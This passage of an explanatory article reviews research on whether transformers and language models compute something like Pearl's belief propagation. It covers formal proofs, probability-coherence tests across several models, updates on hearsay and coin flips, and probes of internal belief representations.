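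One transformer layer performs one round of messages. Coppola gave a computer-checked proof that on a tree the beliefs are exact after as many rounds as there are links in the longest path. On graphs with loops, where the two inputs may rest on the same evidence, the construction has the same faults as any other program that runs belief propagation.

Coppola also proved that every transformer whose transforming step uses the sigmoid function performs rounds of belief propagation on some graph, whatever the transformer's weights. The sigmoid function turns log odds into probabilities. The result is much weaker than it sounds, because the proof builds the graph out of the transformer's own weights, and Coppola describes it as definitional. He argues that the match is still informative because nobody designed transformers to do belief propagation. But a transformer with random weights satisfies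 the theorem too, and its graph needn't describe anything outside the transformer.

To test whether training finds suitable weights, Coppola generated 20,000 graphs, each with two variables and one link with a random table. He trained a transformer with about 5,000 weights on 18,000 of them and tested it on the rest. Its mean error was 0.000752. However, each answer takes only three additions and a division. For example, if the link's table gives 0.2 to "no, no", 0.3 to "no, yes", 0.4 to "yes, no" and 0.6 to "yes, yes", the probability that the first variable is "yes" is (0.4 + 0.6) / 1.5, or 0.667. With only two variables, no evidence can come back to where it started, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would find the rule that a node must leave out what the recipient sent.

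Coppola proved that a sigmoid transformer whose answers are exact for every input must have the belief propagation weights. His proofs don't cover the transformer he trained, which used ReLU instead of sigmoid, and he accepts that it may reach its answers some other way. The transformers of Garnier-Brun and colleagues also used ReLU.

### Do language models' probabilities fit together?

Ordinary text doesn't come with a table of exact probabilities, so researchers can't compare a language model with belief propagation on it. They can check whether the probabilities that a model states agree with each other. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this for seven models in October 2026. In one of his problems, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, is either careful or careless. The correct probability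 that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the probability that it closes is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked the model for each probability in a separate chat, then compared its direct answer with the sum built from its other answers. A node in Pearl's method computes the same kind of sum for its pi. A model can pass this test with wrong probabilities as long as they are consistent with each other. Potash measured the gaps in log odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

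| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists when the question is reworded | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

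The persistent gap comes from a subset of the problems and gives more weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average. It is clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The models did not all run at the same reasoning setting, so close rankings are unreliable.

GPT and Opus were off by less than two percentage points on average. All seven models were nearly perfect on simple problems where the prompt gave every number. The gaps grew when the prompt used words such as "usually". They were largest when the question also combined several linked claims, where the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.16 for GPT. Models that reasoned longer didn't have smaller gaps, and neither did rewordings of the same question that drew longer reasoning.

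A large gap is a useful sign that a model's direct answer may be wrong. Each model's direct answers were two to five times as wrong when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Potash chose the test partly because LawZero, an AI safety organisation, plans to train a predictor whose probabilities must agree in this way.

Potash's prompts contained all the relevant evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also asked models about future events, where they had to rely on what they knew. If a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, someone betting at those probabilities would pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and the older Qwen-2.5-32B mostly gave contradictory answers of this general kind when each question came in a separate chat. When all the questions came in one chat, contradictions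 fell to 10% of cases for Gemini and one case in 30 for Gemma. A Bayesian network computes every answer from the same tables, but separate chats share only the model's weights, not its earlier answers.

### When new evidence arrives

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how much one new sentence changes the probability a model gives to a statement. Human annotators had already marked whether each sentence made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the probabilities moved in the marked direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of the set-ups, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model.

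Virtual evidence would also give a report less weight than a known fact. But in several set-ups the hearsay wording made models update in the wrong direction more often, which discounting alone wouldn't do. These everyday statements have no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the models updated by the right amount.

If every bias of a coin is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads on the next flip after 8 heads in 10 flips is 9/12, or 0.75. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave such sequences, one flip at a time, to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old. The models' estimates moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to one half and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The researchers read each probability directly from the model's next word, which left no room for reasoning.

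Newer models write the calculation out when they have room to. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that the reasoning models it tested set up Bayes' rule correctly in writing and that most of their mistakes were in arithmetic. Their answers are therefore good evidence that they can update beliefs, but they reveal little about what the layers compute, just as a person who can add a column of numbers on paper may be unable to do it in her head.

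### Inside models trained on text

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of Gemma-2 9B, a 2024 model, after extra training on a guessing task. In each of five rounds, a user chooses one of three flights, and the model has to work out the user's preferences to recommend one. One copy of the model was trained on the user's actual choices, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong because the assistant doesn't yet know those preferences.

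The second copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the first copy 69%. The original model was close to chance. Some of the difference between the copies is expected, because the second had trained on the standard that the test used. Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both copies, more accurately in the second. When Tsvilodub and colleagues changed these beliefs in the second copy, its recommendations partly changed to match. Moving the second copy's beliefs into the first improved the first, but not to the second's level. So the extra training gave the model usable degrees of belief, though the original model, trained on text, showed little sign of them on this task.

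Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, studied models without such training, including Pythia, Phi-2 and versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek. In the last layer, a model's internal values tend to lie along a line, and their position on it varies with how uncertain the model is about the next word. Small transformers that have learned exact updating show the same pattern. Disturbing this line in a small Pythia model broke the pattern, but did not make the model's updating from examples proportionately worse. The line therefore seems to reflect the model's uncertainty without being the only place where the model computes it.

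Agarwal, Dalal and Misra don't claim that these models compute exact probabilities for natural language. Unlike the probes on the 16-symbol sequences, their experiments didn't look for messages moving through a known tree. It is still an open question whether any model trained on ordinary text uses something like Pearl's procedure.
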